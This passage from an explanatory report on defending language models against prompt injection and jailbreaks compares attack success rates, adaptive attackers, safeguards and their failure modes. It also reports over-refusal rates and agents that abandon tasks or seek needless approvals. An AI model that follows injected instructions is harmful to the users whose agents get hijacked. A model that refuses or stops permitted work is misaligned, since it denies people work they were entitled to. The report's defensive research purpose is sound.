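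Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the gains from longer reasoning on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but found that it consistently made models less robust when attackers could read the reasoning. This is plausibly because longer text has more places for forbidden information to appear. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers may be able to extract it, and a model that calls tools while it reasons can do harm before it reaches an answer.

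Extended reasoning had mixed effects on one production model's resistance to prompt injection. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests of that model's predecessor, Opus 4.8, with and without extended reasoning. In coding tasks, reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, from 17.44% of attempts to 7.03%. In a browser, it raised the success rate of injections written by professional red teamers from 17.8% of attempts to 31.5%.

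### Attackers that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attacks tailored to each defence defeated most of the published defences it tested. Later training increasingly uses attackers that also adapt. GPT-Red tests its draft attacks on the target model and revises them, and PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new techniques. Anthropic now cites Nasr et al. in its system cards when it warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

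Training against an adaptive attacker makes the training attacks harder, but the finished model still faces attackers that can adapt to it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic shows how much difference a better attacker can make. Gray Swan had trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success:

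| Model, with extended reasoning | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looks quite robust in the first column, and clearly more robust than Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker reversed that order. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test's own scenarios, and real attackers seldom know their target so well or get 200 tries unnoticed. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday risk. But the first two columns cover the same models and scenarios, so the jump between them comes from the attacker.

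### Claude with and without its safeguards

Anthropic's browser tests separate the model from much of the protection around it. The three tests below use different attacks and different counting rules, so only rows from the same test can be compared:

| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
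| Professional red teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Professional red teamers' attacks, 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

In the Opus 4.5 announcement, Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encountered. The attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work. Improved safeguards cut the attack success rate five- to sevenfold on each of four Claude models, while the older safeguards only reduced Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 7.6%. Without safeguards, the worst model's rate was less than twice the best model's (13.8% against 8.0%). In this test, better safeguards lowered the success rate more than a better model did, and adversarial training accounts for only an unknown part of the difference between models.

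The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 looks wider when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded than by the share of environments with at least one success. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments against Opus 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5. The attacker succeeded about four times out of ten in each of those 11 environments against Opus 5, a higher rate than in the 9 against Sonnet 5.

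The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the 0% figures depend on auto mode, Anthropic's combination of injection probes and an action classifier. Even for the whole system, the true failure rate may not be zero. If the 129 environments were a random sample of those an agent might meet, no failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. They aren't a random sample, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

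The results for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, are harder to interpret because one safeguard stayed on when Anthropic tested the model "alone". With this safeguard, an older Claude model answers when a classifier suspects that a request involves dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology. In the 110-environment test, older models handled about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks therefore succeeded in about 12% of the attempts that an older model handled and in less than 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

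The difference between the models is even larger in the coding results. Every successful attack by the stronger Shade came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful injection. This may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, since the classifier chose which requests it answered and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Even so, a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

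### Over-refusal

In the WildJailbreak and IH-Challenge experiments, models refused far more legitimate requests when researchers left out training examples that looked harmful but were harmless. Over-refusal therefore depends partly on the choice of training data, although the self-play systems became somewhat less likely to answer even when their training included harmless prompts.

Production models can refuse very few ordinary sensitive questions. Through Anthropic's API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of a set of sensitive but acceptable requests, Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, the rates rose to 0.34%, 0.47% and 1.54% respectively, so some over-refusal comes from the product rather than from training.

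Sonnet 5 was the hardest of these models to hijack in the browser and coding tests, and it also refused the most harmless requests. It completed 96.9% of a set of legitimate security tasks, compared with 99.7% for Opus 5. These results are consistent with a trade-off, but comparing three models that differ in many ways can't establish one. Anthropic chose the harmless requests for their sensitive subjects and doesn't describe them as imitations of jailbreaks, so the test may miss the kind of over-refusal that adversarial training is most likely to cause.

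External safeguards also produce false alarms. Anthropic tuned its safeguards conservatively when it launched Fable 5, the first public model of its class. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions, so the false alarm rate is lower. A developer can adjust a classifier after release, which is easier than retraining a model that has learned to refuse too much.

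### Agents that stop work

For an agent, excessive caution often means abandoning a task, which most attack success rates count as a win for the defender.

Because most pages are harmless, an agent with even a small tendency to stop could abandon many legitimate tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 10,000 contains an injection and the agent wrongly abandons 1% of tasks on clean pages. It would drop about 100 legitimate tasks for every injection it met. Developers therefore need to measure task completion on clean pages as well as under attack.

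OpenAI and He et al. both reward the defender for finishing the user's task to prevent this, but there is little published evidence of how well it works. OpenAI gives no over-refusal rates for GPT-5.6, and PIPETTE's test on clean tasks was too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points.

Current products show some evidence of unnecessary caution. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that agents may ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work, and treats this as caution that builds up during use. Anthropic doesn't attribute the behaviour to adversarial training or report how often it happens, and it may be unrelated to resistance to injection.

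### Lost ability and computing costs

Adversarial training usually didn't reduce the accuracy of Howe and colleagues' classifiers on ordinary inputs, but a classifier performs only one task and can't give evasive answers. The results for chat models vary far more. IH-Challenge lowered GPT-5-Mini's results in chat comparisons by only a few points, whereas training with perturbed embeddings eliminated most of Mistral 7B's win rate. Whether robustness comes with a severe loss of ability therefore depends on the method, the settings and how much ordinary data the trainer mixes in.

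The compute required varies just as widely. For the Pythia spam classifiers, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining cut one attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. Attacking a single email took a tenth as much compute as the entire defence, so an attacker who targeted many emails individually would soon use more compute than the defence had.

At the other extreme, training OpenAI's GPT-Red alone took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, though OpenAI can spread that compute over several models. Reasoning instead adds a cost to every request, which the developer or user pays. Anthropic says that moving Fable 5.2 from medium to high effort makes turns noticeably longer and uses more tokens, but improves most results in coding and office work.

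### Keeping a strong attacker

A developer that trains a powerful attacker model also has to keep it secure. Anyone who stole it would have a tool trained to attack that developer's models, and it might work on other companies' models too.

Shade gives some idea of how well such a tool can work on a newer model. Gray Swan trained the original version on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against Opus 5. With no fallback to an older model, it found at least one successful attack in 13 of 40 scenarios. It had been trained on those same scenarios, so a thief with different targets would probably do worse.

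To reduce this risk, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and uses it only to strengthen its own models. Some risk remains, and no developer has published an estimate of how likely such a theft is or how much harm it would do. Developers also have to weigh this risk against the risk of not building strong attackers, since others can train them on open models and discover the same weaknesses first.

### Why a low success rate can still matter

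An attacker needs only one success, so a low success rate per attempt can add up. VentureBeat reports that in computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Safeguards helped, but attackers who had 200 attempts against them still succeeded more often than attackers who had one attempt without them. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 99% after only 24 attempts, so some cases were much harder than others.

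When attacks succeed less often, the chance that at least one succeeds can grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, the Fable 5.1 card reports an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for fifteen. If the attempts were independent, the rate for fifteen would be 5.8%. The rates for Fable 5.1 were lower, at 0.1% and 1.0%.

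Attackers can also improve their chances by reaching more people. If an email containing a prompt injection has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each agent that reads it, sending it to 1,000 inboxes produces one success on average. Agents that run on the same model will often react the same way, so the email may instead hijack most of them or almost none. An attacker who can first test emails on a personal account would send only one that worked.

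Anthropic argues that real attackers are more likely to be caught the more they try, and that they seldom know the exact system they are attacking. For both reasons, its tests are harsher than ordinary use. These reasons apply less well to attackers who practise in private on a model anyone can download, or to jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and can see every reply. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an outside test in which some automated jailbreaks still worked on heavily tested Claude models.

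Adversarial training can lower all these rates, but it can't guarantee that they are zero, because the training covers only the attacks that the search found and the tests cover only those that the testers tried. Even a small change to an attack can make it succeed. The classifiers that resisted an attack at the end of an input failed when it was moved to the beginning.

More training wouldn't necessarily close the gap. With images, researchers can specify exactly which changes an attacker may make. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 system that Wang and colleagues trained under such a limit on about 5 billion examples, yet it classified only 71% of images correctly under attack, compared with 83.9% of unaltered ones. Text has no comparable limit, and a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Training can make the model much better at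 telling them apart, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will never follow instructions in the data. A permission check outside the model can block a particular action, so an agent with no access to the user's bank account can't empty it, whatever instructions appear on the page it is reading.
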